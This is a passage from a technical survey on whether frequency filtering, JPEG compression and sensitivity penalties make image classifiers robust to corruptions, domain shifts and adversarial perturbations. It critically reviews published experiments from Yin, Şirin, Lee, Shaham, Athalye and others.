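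Shao and colleagues directly tested whether reliance on certain frequencies makes a network robust. They began with networks trained both to classify images and to imitate activity recorded in seven areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas in the visual pathway resisted attacks better. Across these networks and several controls, robustness increased with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98) and with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87), but decreased with the share between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81).

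They then trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of every frequency outside the band, which destroys the visible structure there but keeps the strength of each frequency. Training networks to rely on the range from 28 to 56 cycles did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training them to rely on low frequencies improved robustness modestly, although it changed their frequency reliance much more than imitating brain activity had. The near-perfect correlation was therefore a poor predictor of what would make a network robust. Phase scrambling during training differs from filtering, so a filter could have a different effect.

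The result also depends on the kind of attack used for the measurement. Nie and colleagues found that per-pixel attacks on CLIP worked best at middle to high frequencies. When they instead adjusted the colours of the whole image, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.9% to 2.2%, and they note that the misleading colours survive low-pass filtering.

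## Experiments with filters under corruptions and domain changes

Experimenters test whether removing a frequency band makes a classifier more accurate on shifted images. They filter the images, usually in both training and testing, and then measure accuracy on degraded images or images from another source. Some experiments support removing high frequencies, and others support removing low ones.

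### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the experiments use ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, as in CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

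Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark's score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. For corruption c at severities s = 1 to 5,

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

where E is the error rate. The mean over the fifteen corruptions, in per cent, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error from both sums, the newer networks no longer looked more robust than AlexNet.

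"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how networks cope with unfamiliar ones. Training a network through a low-pass filter comes close to breaking this rule, because the filter blurs images and four of the fifteen corruptions are types of blur.

### A low-pass filter on photographs

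Yin and colleagues wanted to explain why adding Gaussian noise to the training images, or training adversarially, made networks more accurate under noise and many kinds of blur but less accurate under fog and reduced contrast. They suspected that both methods made networks depend more on low frequencies.

Their main tool was the Fourier heat map. They added a single pattern of stripes to each test image, at a fixed strength and with a random sign in each colour channel, and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every pattern and plotted the error rates on a square with zero frequency in the middle. Both training methods greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. When they added noise made only of the lowest frequencies (a square of width 3), the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the networks trained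 with either method.

Filtering tests the explanation more directly because it forces a network to depend on the remaining frequencies. The team put a low-pass or high-pass filter in front of the networks during both training and testing.

| Accuracy in % | CIFAR-10, no filter | Low-pass, width 15 | High-pass, width 31 | ImageNet, no filter | Low-pass, width 45 | High-pass, width 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
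| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 84.1 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 47.9 |

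The results on CIFAR-10 roughly match what the explanation predicts. The low-pass filter raised accuracy on twelve of the fifteen corruptions and lowered it on fog, contrast and brightness. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on all fifteen, but least on fog, contrast, brightness and the other corruptions that mostly change low frequencies.

The 5.7-point average gain on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the choice of corruptions. It comes entirely from the five kinds of blur and from pixelation, while gains and losses on the other nine corruptions cancel almost exactly. Yin and colleagues also used Gaussian blur and speckle noise in place of the standard benchmark's Gaussian noise and frost, so their average includes one more blur than the benchmark does. Of the twelve corruptions they tested on ImageNet, three were blurs and one was pixelation. On the other eight, the low-pass filter lowered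 average accuracy by 2.8 points.

Blur helps the filter's score so much because a network trained without fine detail loses little when blur removes it. The filter helps less with noise because it removes only the part above the cutoff, and the rest still reaches the network. On CIFAR-10, filtering raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, whereas training on Gaussian noise raised it by 25.

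Filtering also had opposite effects on the two datasets under some corruptions. Low-pass filtering raised accuracy on JPEG images by 4 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 9 points on ImageNet. High-pass filtering lowered accuracy in fog on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 7 points on ImageNet, although it deleted under 1% of the coefficients. These results don't measure how well a fixed cutoff transfers, because the low-pass cutoff was 8 cycles per image (0.25 cycles per pixel) on CIFAR-10 and 23 cycles per image (about 0.10 cycles per pixel for 224-pixel images) on ImageNet.

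Training on varied images worked better than either filter. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training. The team removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those, and still measured 86.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 94.6% in fog and 96.9% on clean images. A filter is worth the loss in clean accuracy only if it beats this kind of training, which the width-15 filter does not do.

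### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues tested whether a corruption's effect depends only on its strength at each frequency. If it does, training on noise with the spectrum of fog should protect a network from fog. They measured fog's typical strength at each frequency, generated random noise with the same strengths, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this "fog noise" added.

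| Accuracy in fog, by severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network less accurate at every fog severity, and by 28 points in the thickest fog. Its heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency stripes, but robustness at the frequencies that fog changes was not enough to make it robust to fog.

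One explanation is that natural images are mostly low-frequency, so a network loses much less by learning to ignore high frequencies than low ones. The spectrum also doesn't capture everything fog does. Fog brightens a picture and weakens its contrast, so the change depends on the picture, whereas the artificial noise is independent of the picture and equally likely to darken or brighten a region. A spectral account therefore seems to work well for noise and blur, but it cannot by itself predict what will help against fog.

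Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2020) similarly argue, in *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation*, that a high-pass filter cannot repair low-frequency corruptions because it would also discard useful content. They therefore train on altered images to handle these corruptions, and add a "low-pass" activation function to handle noise. This function weakens large activations, whatever their spatial frequency, so it is low-pass only by analogy. They also call blur a low-frequency corruption, whereas Yin and colleagues call it high-frequency because it changes high-frequency detail. So a claim that a method handles low-frequency corruptions may refer to blur in one paper and fog in another.

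### Removing low frequencies from textures

These early tests used only photographs of objects. In June 2026, Şirin and colleagues reported the opposite preference on images where texture matters more than outline. Their main datasets are SPIDER (microscope images of colorectal tissue, 14 classes), TextileNet (fabrics, 27 classes), GTOS (ground surfaces, 40 classes) and TinyGenImages (photographs and AI-generated pictures, which the classifier must tell apart).

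They take the DCT of the whole image and remove coefficients one diagonal at a time, starting from the corner that holds the average. Each diagonal counts as one component, and the first contains only the average of each colour channel. Removing seventeen diagonals from a 224-pixel image deletes 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel, with frequencies of up to 8 cycles per image along a row or column. For each number of removed components, they train a new network on filtered images and test it on images filtered the same way.

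Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on unshifted images by up to 10 points, with gains in ten of twelve combinations of four networks and the tissue, fabric and ground datasets. The exceptions were two vision transformers on the fabric dataset, TextileNet, whose pictures show people wearing the fabrics and so contain much irrelevant coarse structure. The networks depended heavily on a few of the lowest-frequency components before filtering, but their reliance spread over higher frequencies afterwards.

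The paper's results for different training settings give more detail on where the gain comes from. Each row of the table gives the average over six settings.

| Accuracy in %, by number of components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground surfaces, ResNet-50 trained with SGD | 69.0 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Ground surfaces, ResNet-50 trained with Adam | 69.7 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
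| Tissue, small vision transformer | 78.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 |

Removing the first component produces nearly all of the gain. In these cases, the useful operation is subtracting each image's average colour, and removing more coarse structure adds at most a point. This makes the method easier to use elsewhere, because subtracting an average requires no cutoff. It also makes the result less surprising as a finding about texture, since a network that learns to associate a type of ground with the light on the day of the photograph will do better without that cue. Training with random changes of brightness and colour might have a similar effect. Fabrics may need more filtering, since the best number of components for TextileNet was seventeen.

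An in-distribution gain like this cannot occur in the two-band model, so it must come from how real networks learn. Simplicity bias is a plausible reason.

Even the mildest fog lowered the accuracy of the unfiltered texture networks by as much as 70 points, and removing low frequencies recovered up to 40 points. The filtered networks' best accuracy in fog was still well below their accuracy on clear images, because fog also changes high frequencies a little and the filtered networks were more sensitive to those changes. Gaussian blur did little harm to the unfiltered networks, which hardly used fine detail. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy under blur in some tests and lowered it in others, because the networks then depended on detail that blur destroys.

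On CIFAR-10, by contrast, removing low frequencies raised clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and accuracy fell sharply after the sixth component. The network relied more evenly on the lower half of the spectrum, and mild fog barely affected it. Results on galaxy pictures and EuroSAT satellite images fell in between. Filtering lowered accuracy by about 1 point on clean images and raised it by 3 to 7 points on average over three corruptions.

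### New backgrounds and pretrained networks

NICO++ tests a real change of domain, with 60 classes, such as rabbits and flowers, photographed against six kinds of background: autumn scenes, dim light, grass, outdoor scenes, rock and water. Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on four backgrounds and tested them on another. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8 points in one split and 4 in another, and they report improvements in seven more splits, some with only one training background.

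The NICO++ classes are ordinary objects with distinctive shapes, so the benefit cannot depend on the task being about texture. Like the texture images, these photographs contain a coarse cue, here the background, that is associated with the class in training but changes in the test. Removing low frequencies also raised the accuracy of a detector of AI-generated images by up to 25 points when it was trained on images from one generator, Midjourney, and tested on images from another, Glide.

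Filtering helped some pretrained networks and hurt others. The team kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a final linear layer on its features of filtered images. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies raised the accuracy of DINOv2, a network pretrained on images alone, by 1.5 points on clean images and up to 4 on corrupted ones. The accuracy of the larger DINOv3 held at first and then declined, while CLIP's fell sharply. On tissue, the specialised model Hibou-L stayed at about 90%, while CONCH, which learned from images and text, fell sharply from 82%. A much smaller ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 84% without filtering and 88% with the right filter, close to the best specialised model.

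Şirin and colleagues interpret the drops as a strong bias of CLIP and CONCH towards low frequencies. But the fixed networks were trained on unfiltered images, so filtering their inputs is close to filtering only at test time, and much of the loss may instead come from unfamiliar input.

A network can classify filtered images much more accurately if it was trained on similarly filtered images. When Krishnamachari and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 test images through a circular low-pass filter that kept frequencies up to 7 cycles per image, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 94.9% to 24.9%. A network trained with the width-15 square filter, which keeps the same frequencies along rows and columns and some more in the corners, scored 92.4%. The networks and mask shapes differ, but not enough to account for the 67.5-point gap.

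### Filters inside the network

A filter can act on a convolutional network's feature maps as well as on pixels. Each layer produces these maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The frequencies in a map's Fourier transform describe how the pattern's strength varies across the image, not how fine the pattern is. For example, a tight weave that covers the whole image has high frequencies in its pixels, but a unit that detects the weave responds almost equally everywhere, so its map is low-frequency.

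*Deep Frequency Filtering for Domain Generalization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; presented at CVPR 2023) describes a module that learns its own filter. The module converts half of a layer's feature maps to frequencies, uses them to compute a separate mask for each image with values between 0 and 1, multiplies the frequencies by the mask and converts the result back. The other half goes through ordinary convolutions. During training, a second classifier is trained to predict which domain an image came from, and the network learns features that make this prediction difficult.

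They tested this on Office-Home, a dataset of about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of objects in four domains. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth.

| Domain left out of training | Art | Clip art | Product photos | Everyday photos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.2% | 45.9% | 70.9% | 73.2% | 60.5% |
| MixStyle, the best earlier method in the comparison | 58.7% | 53.4% | 74.2% | 75.9% | 65.5% |
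| Deep Frequency Filtering | 65.4% | 53.7% | 74.9% | 76.5% | 67.6% |

The comparison overstates the filter's contribution. The new network has a different architecture from the plain ResNet-18, and it was also more accurate on ImageNet after pretraining (72.3% against 69.8%). Some of the 7-point gain probably comes from this better starting point.

An experiment on person re-identification, the task of finding other pictures of the same person, tests a fixed filter more directly. Lin and colleagues trained on three image collections, tested on a fourth, and compared a separate mask for each image with one learned mask for all images. The score is the share of searches whose top result is correct.

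| Top result correct, by collection left out | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-branch network without a mask | 84.7% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| One mask for all images | 85.8% | 36.3% | 45.4% |
| A separate mask for each image | 87.1% | 41.1% | 50.5% |

The shared mask, the nearest thing here to a fixed cutoff, improved on the unfiltered network by about one point or less, while masks adapted to each image gained 2 to 6 points. The learned masks tended to strengthen low frequencies and weaken high ones, but the differences between images evidently mattered more than this shared tendency.

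Lee, Lee and Kwak (2025), in *Deep Edge Filter*, do the reverse and remove low frequencies from the feature maps. At one layer of the network, they replace the features h with

h − LPF(h)

where LPF is a low-pass filter, usually a plain average over neighbouring positions. They reason that features store the peculiarities of a domain, such as lighting or background texture, in slow variations and the useful content in abrupt ones. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the filter raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 49.6% to 57.7% and a vision transformer's from 60.8% to 68.1%, for about a point or less of clean accuracy. Keeping the low frequencies instead reduced the two networks to 39.7% and 48.0%. An ordinary trainable layer with the same amount of computation also did not help, which rules out extra computation as the explanation.

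The gains were much more uneven on other datasets. On CIFAR-100-C, the convolutional network gained 10.2 points and the transformer gained 0.4. On corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, the convolutional network gained 0.1 points and the transformer gained 1.9, but the convolutional network's accuracy was only about 2% with or without filtering.

On CIFAR-100, the high-pass filter on features raised the convolutional network's accuracy on twelve corruptions, from 10.2% to 25.3% under Gaussian noise and from 16.8% to 50.9% under pixelation, for example. It lowered accuracy on the other three, which were fog, contrast and brightness. These results go against the intuition behind the method, which suggests that removing slow variations should protect against fog. The low-pass filter on CIFAR-10 pixels lowered accuracy on the same three corruptions, so a high-pass filter on features can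 evidently have much the same effect as a low-pass filter on pixels.

To test domain shift, Lee and colleagues averaged the features of a large CLIP-type model over a few example images per class, then assigned images from another domain to the class with the nearest average. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, the filter raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.2% when the examples were photographs and the test images sketches, and from 54.3% to 60.1% the other way round. On the larger DomainNet collection, the gains for the same two shifts were only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

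### Penalties on sensitivity

Filtering deletes information outright. Krishnamachari and colleagues instead leave the images whole and train the network to be less sensitive to chosen frequencies. They compute the gradient of the loss at each frequency and let P_k be the share of its power at k cycles per image. Training then minimises

L = L_CE + λ·L_SFS

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, L_SFS penalises unwanted sensitivity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an image N pixels wide, the low-frequency version penalises the sum of P_k for k above N/6, which is about 37 cycles per image at 224 pixels and 5 at 32. An all-frequency version rewards the network for spreading its sensitivity evenly.

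They trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on corruptions at the second severity.

| Accuracy in % | Clean | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Low-frequency penalty, λ = 1 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| All-frequency penalty, λ = 0.5 | 88.5 | 65.8 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

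A network trained to favour low frequencies did best on blur, as the filter experiments would suggest, but here it lost no accuracy in fog. A network trained to spread its sensitivity over all frequencies did better on weather and contrast corruptions. Its accuracy rose by 15 points in fog and by 3.9 points on clean images, so a general improvement explains only part of its advantage.

On CIFAR-10, the all-frequency penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 87.9%, so its earlier benefit on clean images did not transfer. The low-frequency version caused a larger drop of 7.8 points, although it had barely lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes. These losses are consistent with the sensitivity measurements, in which CIFAR-10 networks relied more on high frequencies.

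A penalty also allows combinations that a filter cannot produce. Networks trained only on the middle frequencies of CIFAR-10 images scored about 33% on ordinary test images. A network with a penalty on both low and high frequencies, which could still use some information from outside the middle band, scored about 90%.

Low-pass filtering can also harm calibration, which accuracy does not measure. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) trains networks on a mixture of original images and images filtered with JPEG-style tables, to make them rely less on fine detail specific to the source. Stronger filtering made the networks underconfident on source images, meaning they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied. In a hospital that sends doubtful cases to a specialist, using such a network would lead to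 too many referrals, even if its labels were as accurate as before.

### Why the useful direction reverses

The apparent conflict between the results on photographs and on textures is partly a matter of scale. On 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, the low-pass filter removed frequencies from 23 cycles per image upwards. On fabrics, the high-pass filter removed those up to about 8. Frequencies between 9 and 22 pass through both. Şirin and colleagues also found that they could remove much of the high-frequency end from texture images with little loss. Their networks needed detail finer than the overall shading, but much of that detail would still count as low-frequency in other papers.

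The rest of the reversal seems to depend on which frequencies the shift changes and which ones carry misleading cues. Noise, blur and pixelation mostly change fine detail, so a network that doesn't use fine detail loses less accuracy. Fog, lighting and backgrounds change coarse structure, so removing the coarsest components helps if the classes can be told apart without them, as they can for fabrics and tissue. On CIFAR-10, a few coarse components carry much of the outline of a ship or a dog, and removing more than six of them sharply lowers accuracy.

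The type of image therefore does not determine whether a low-pass or high-pass filter will help. The same fabric classifier may benefit from one in fog and the other under noise. To choose a filter, an engineer has to know the likely shift and which frequencies distinguish the classes, but only the latter can be measured on the source dataset.

### How the experimenters chose their settings

A reported gain is too optimistic if the experimenter chose the setting on the same images that produced it.

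| Study | Setting | Basis for the choice | Images behind the reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şirin and colleagues, unshifted images | Number of components removed | Highest validation accuracy | The same validation images, with similar results on separate test images |
| Şirin and colleagues, NICO++ | Number of components removed | Curve of accuracy on the new background | The same new background |
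| Lee and colleagues | Layer and size of the averaging window | Not stated; gains on CIFAR-10-C vary with both | CIFAR-10-C |
| Lin and colleagues | Mask | Learned from the source domains | The domain left out of training |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Strength λ | Sensitivity measured on source images | Corrupted images |

Trying several numbers of removed components and reporting the best result probably matters little for the unshifted texture images. The validation set for ground surfaces has a few thousand images, so its sampling error is under a point, and the search could inflate the best result by perhaps a point or two. Removing the average alone gained 7 points and required no search. The gains on NICO++ are less certain. Removing some number of components helps on a new background, but a developer without labelled images from that background would not know how many to remove.

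Lee and colleagues varied the filter's layer and window size on CIFAR-10-C. The convolutional network gained up to 9.6 points, while filtering the transformer's early layers tended to reduce its accuracy. The transformer used a window of 5 positions on the CIFAR datasets and 3 on ImageNet images. The 8-point gain on CIFAR-10-C is about three times the standard deviation between training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a setting that suits this benchmark.

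The rule Krishnamachari and colleagues use to choose λ needs no target images. They raise λ until the network's sensitivity on source images has the intended shape, which gave λ = 0.5. However, their best result on defocus blur, 71.5%, came from λ = 1. The network scored 63.4% at λ = 0.5, so following the rule would have lost about two thirds of the gain. The rule also does not determine which frequencies to favour. They recommend using prior knowledge of the target for this, and regard making the choice without labelled target images as an unsolved problem.

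## Experiments with filters as a defence on a single dataset

Researchers have also tested filters against adversarial perturbations, usually on one dataset and with an attacker who did not know about the filter. Many of these experiments found large gains, but most of the gains vanished when someone attacked the filter and the network together.

### JPEG compression

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that nearly all image datasets consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation probably turns an image into one that JPEG could not have produced, so compressing it again might undo the damage. They attacked OverFeat, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases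 the error. The attacker knew the network but not that the defender would compress the images at quality 75.

| Accuracy in % (58 without attack) | ε = 1/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Attacked, then compressed | 48 | 26 | 17 |

Compression recovered 25 of the 35 points lost to the weakest attack, but only 8 of the 49 lost to the strongest. One partial explanation is JPEG's rounding. At quality 75, JPEG uses the standard brightness table to round each coefficient to a multiple of a number between 5 and about 60. A perturbation of one brightness step per pixel typically adds about 1 to each coefficient, so coefficients that were near zero in the original image still round to zero. A perturbation of ten steps adds about 10, which is enough to survive rounding at many of the lower frequencies.

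Dziugaite and colleagues also took the changes JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the gain from JPEG did not come merely from disturbing the perturbation. This test does not show that high frequencies are the reason, and the paper does not settle the cause.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, tested nine JPEG qualities, from 100 down to 20, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, which they resized to 48 by 48 pixels. They retrained a small network for each quality, then had the nine networks vote on nine compressed copies of every image. They computed the attacks on the original network, without compression, using FGSM and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

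| Accuracy in % | CIFAR-10, clean | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | DeepFool | Signs, clean | FGSM, ε = 0.08 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.9 | 29.0 | 27.4 | 97.8 | 41.0 | 68.2 |
| Nine networks with JPEG | 83.2 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 98.6 | 73.4 | 91.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the defence removed almost all of the attacks' effect without reducing clean accuracy. But besides compressing the images, it classified them by a vote of nine networks, none of which was the network the perturbations targeted. Perturbations often lose some of their effect on a different network, and the experiment did not include a group of networks retrained without JPEG for comparison. Das and colleagues also suggested that a defender could switch to other JPEG quality levels if an attacker learned of the scheme, so the protection depends partly on secrecy.

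Under strong JPEG compression, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell again, while the traffic signs showed no comparable drop. Das and colleagues suspect this is because CIFAR-10 images are small. JPEG's blocks are always 8 pixels wide, so the slowest variation within a block corresponds to 2 cycles across a 32-pixel image, 3 across a 48-pixel image and 14 across a 224-pixel image. The same quality setting therefore affects coarser features in a smaller image. But the traffic signs, at 48 pixels, are only modestly larger than the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, and it may matter more that traffic signs are designed to be readable from a distance.

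### Other transformations and a plain low-pass filter

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG compression at quality 75 with four other transformations on ImageNet. One rounds pixel values to 3 bits, and another averages predictions over 30 random crops. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. Quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from a library of clean images. The attacker knew the network but not the transformation.

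An ordinary ResNet-50, which scored 76% on clean images, correctly labelled 40–60% of attacked images with random crops and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images and computed new perturbations against the retrained versions. JPEG and 3-bit rounding now gave little protection, although the attacker still did not know about them. The other three protected the network better. Under repeated FGSM steps, with a perturbation 6% as long as the image, accuracy was 44% for crops (65% on clean images), 41% for total variation (66%) and 33% for quilting (70%).

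*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018) compares a plain low-pass filter with other defences, including principal component analysis (PCA) and wavelet soft-thresholding. The experiments used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and applied every defence at test time, without retraining. PCA keeps the directions in which an image's rows or patches vary most. Wavelets are short waves that each cover a small part of the picture, and soft-thresholding shrinks their coefficients and sets the weakest to zero.

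| Clean accuracy in % | Setting | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Low-pass filter | Circle of radius 65 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| JPEG | Quality 23 | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| Wavelet approximation | One level | 90.1 | 93.3 |
| Wavelet soft-thresholding | Standard threshold | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| PCA on rows | 36 components | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| PCA on patches | 13 components | 73.0 | 81.1 |

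At Inception-v3's usual input width of 299 pixels, the low-pass cutoff is 65 cycles per image, or about 0.22 cycles per pixel. The filter keeps 15% of the coefficients and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet filter lowered it by only 5 points, even though it kept just 4% of the coefficients. The images and networks differ, but the comparison again suggests that adding a filter without retraining substantially reduces clean accuracy.

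Shaham and colleagues give accuracy under attack only as graphs. When the attacker knew Inception-v3 but not the defence, JPEG matched or beat the other methods for most attacks and strengths. They had chosen each defence's setting for its performance against this kind of attacker, so this comparison shows every method at its best. When they computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4, the low-pass filter performed poorly against every attack.

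*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit of both compression formats mainly to suppressing high frequencies. In Shaham's experiments, however, a tuned low-pass filter did worse than JPEG and reduced clean accuracy more, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. JPEG keeps strong high frequencies, such as those in a sharp outline, which may account for the difference.

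The loss of detail can also make an effective filter unusable. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, a low-pass filter restored accuracy on tissue images attacked with a fixed noise pattern, but the researchers considered the loss of image quality clinically unacceptable.

### Gaussian blur with a tuned width

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, attacked images with FGSM and then blurred them with a Gaussian filter. They had usually trained the network on blurred images too. The table gives the attack's strength as a share of the brightness range and the filter's size as a share of the image's size. Later experiments on other datasets have used this filter as a baseline.

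| Network and images | Attack strength | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Best filter size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Natural Images (8 classes) | 5% | 20.6% | 91.3% | 10% |
| Same | 20% | 18.8% | 89.4% | 10% |
| Small network, hand gestures (3 classes) | 5% | 73.8% | 94.7% | 8% |
| Same | 20% | 57.6% | 73.8% | 8% |
| EfficientNetB3, Natural Images | 5% | 97.7% | 100% | 7% |
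| Same | 20% | 25.0% | 88.1% | 7% |
| EfficientNetB3, ImageNet | 15% | 69.9% | 78.1% | 7% |
| Same | 20% | 48.1% | 72.0% | 7% |

These gains are remarkable for such large perturbations. A strength of 20% is 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255. But the attack on ImageNet seems to have been weak. At 15%, or about 38/255, the unfiltered EfficientNetB3 still classified 70% of images correctly, whereas Dziugaite's network fell to 23% at 1/255. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok expected their filter to help against stronger gradient attacks such as PGD, but did not test this. They describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as slight and leave it out of their results table.

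The cutoff is also uncertain. If "size" means the standard deviation, as one passage implies, a filter of 7% halves the amplitude at 2.7 cycles per image. Accuracy of 78% on ImageNet's thousand classes is hard to believe with so much blur. If "size" means the full width of the filter window, the cutoff is several times higher. Anyone trying the same filter on another dataset would have to settle this first.

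Ziyadinov and Tereshonok chose the filter size that gave the highest accuracy under attack for each combination of network and dataset. The best size differed between the two networks even on the same images, and Ziyadinov and Tereshonok conclude that it depends on the network, the data and the strength of the attack. Their results show that each combination had a suitable filter, but not that a single filter would work for all of them.

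### Attacks that survive the filter

A filter can fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it if the perturbation lies in the frequencies the filter keeps. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images. They restricted perturbations to the lowest 128 by 128 DCT coefficients of a 299 by 299 pixel image, or 18.3% of all coefficients. These reach about 64 cycles per image along a row or column, almost exactly the cutoff of Shaham's low-pass filter, which would pass about four fifths of them.

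Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defences from the 2017 competition, each of which placed a preprocessing step in front of the same adversarially trained network. The winner used a trained denoiser, and the fourth-placed team used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Sharma and colleagues computed the perturbations on the network alone. The denoiser had removed ordinary perturbations well enough to win the competition, but the low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often against the network with the denoiser as against the network without it.

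The attack worked less well when restricted to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies instead of low ones, so the smaller search space was not the reason for its success. Low frequencies were not a weakness of every network, since the low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted one against an undefended network. The defences had mainly reduced vulnerability at other frequencies, which left the low ones easier to attack. Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies most useful to an attacker also vary between datasets.

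The low-frequency changes were visible at the budget of 16/255, though they rarely altered what a person would call the object. A defender who cares only about invisible perturbations could therefore discount part of this result, but the result still contradicts any claim that the filter protects against every perturbation within the budget.

An attacker who knows about the filter can account for it when computing the perturbation and does not have to guess which frequencies will pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did this for Guo's transformations. They first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest defences kept accuracy above 60% under a perturbation with 1% of the image's norm. At the same strength, their informed attack reduced accuracy under the strongest defence to 0%. It succeeded despite the use of randomness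 and operations without a useful gradient, which Guo and colleagues had considered the main strengths of their best methods.

Shaham and colleagues also tried two informed attacks and found JPEG the most successful defence against both. But those attacks took only one step, so the ranking indicates which defence was hardest to break with little effort. JPEG gives almost no protection against more thorough attacks.

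### Compressors that put detail back

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested JPEG and several neural compressors on ImageNet with much stronger attacks. Some of the neural compressors are designed only for low distortion, meaning that the output stays close to the original pixel by pixel. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that the outputs as a group are hard to distinguish from natural photographs. A realistic compressor may discard the exact texture of leaves and generate a plausible one instead. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, while MRIC and CRDR have adjustable realism.

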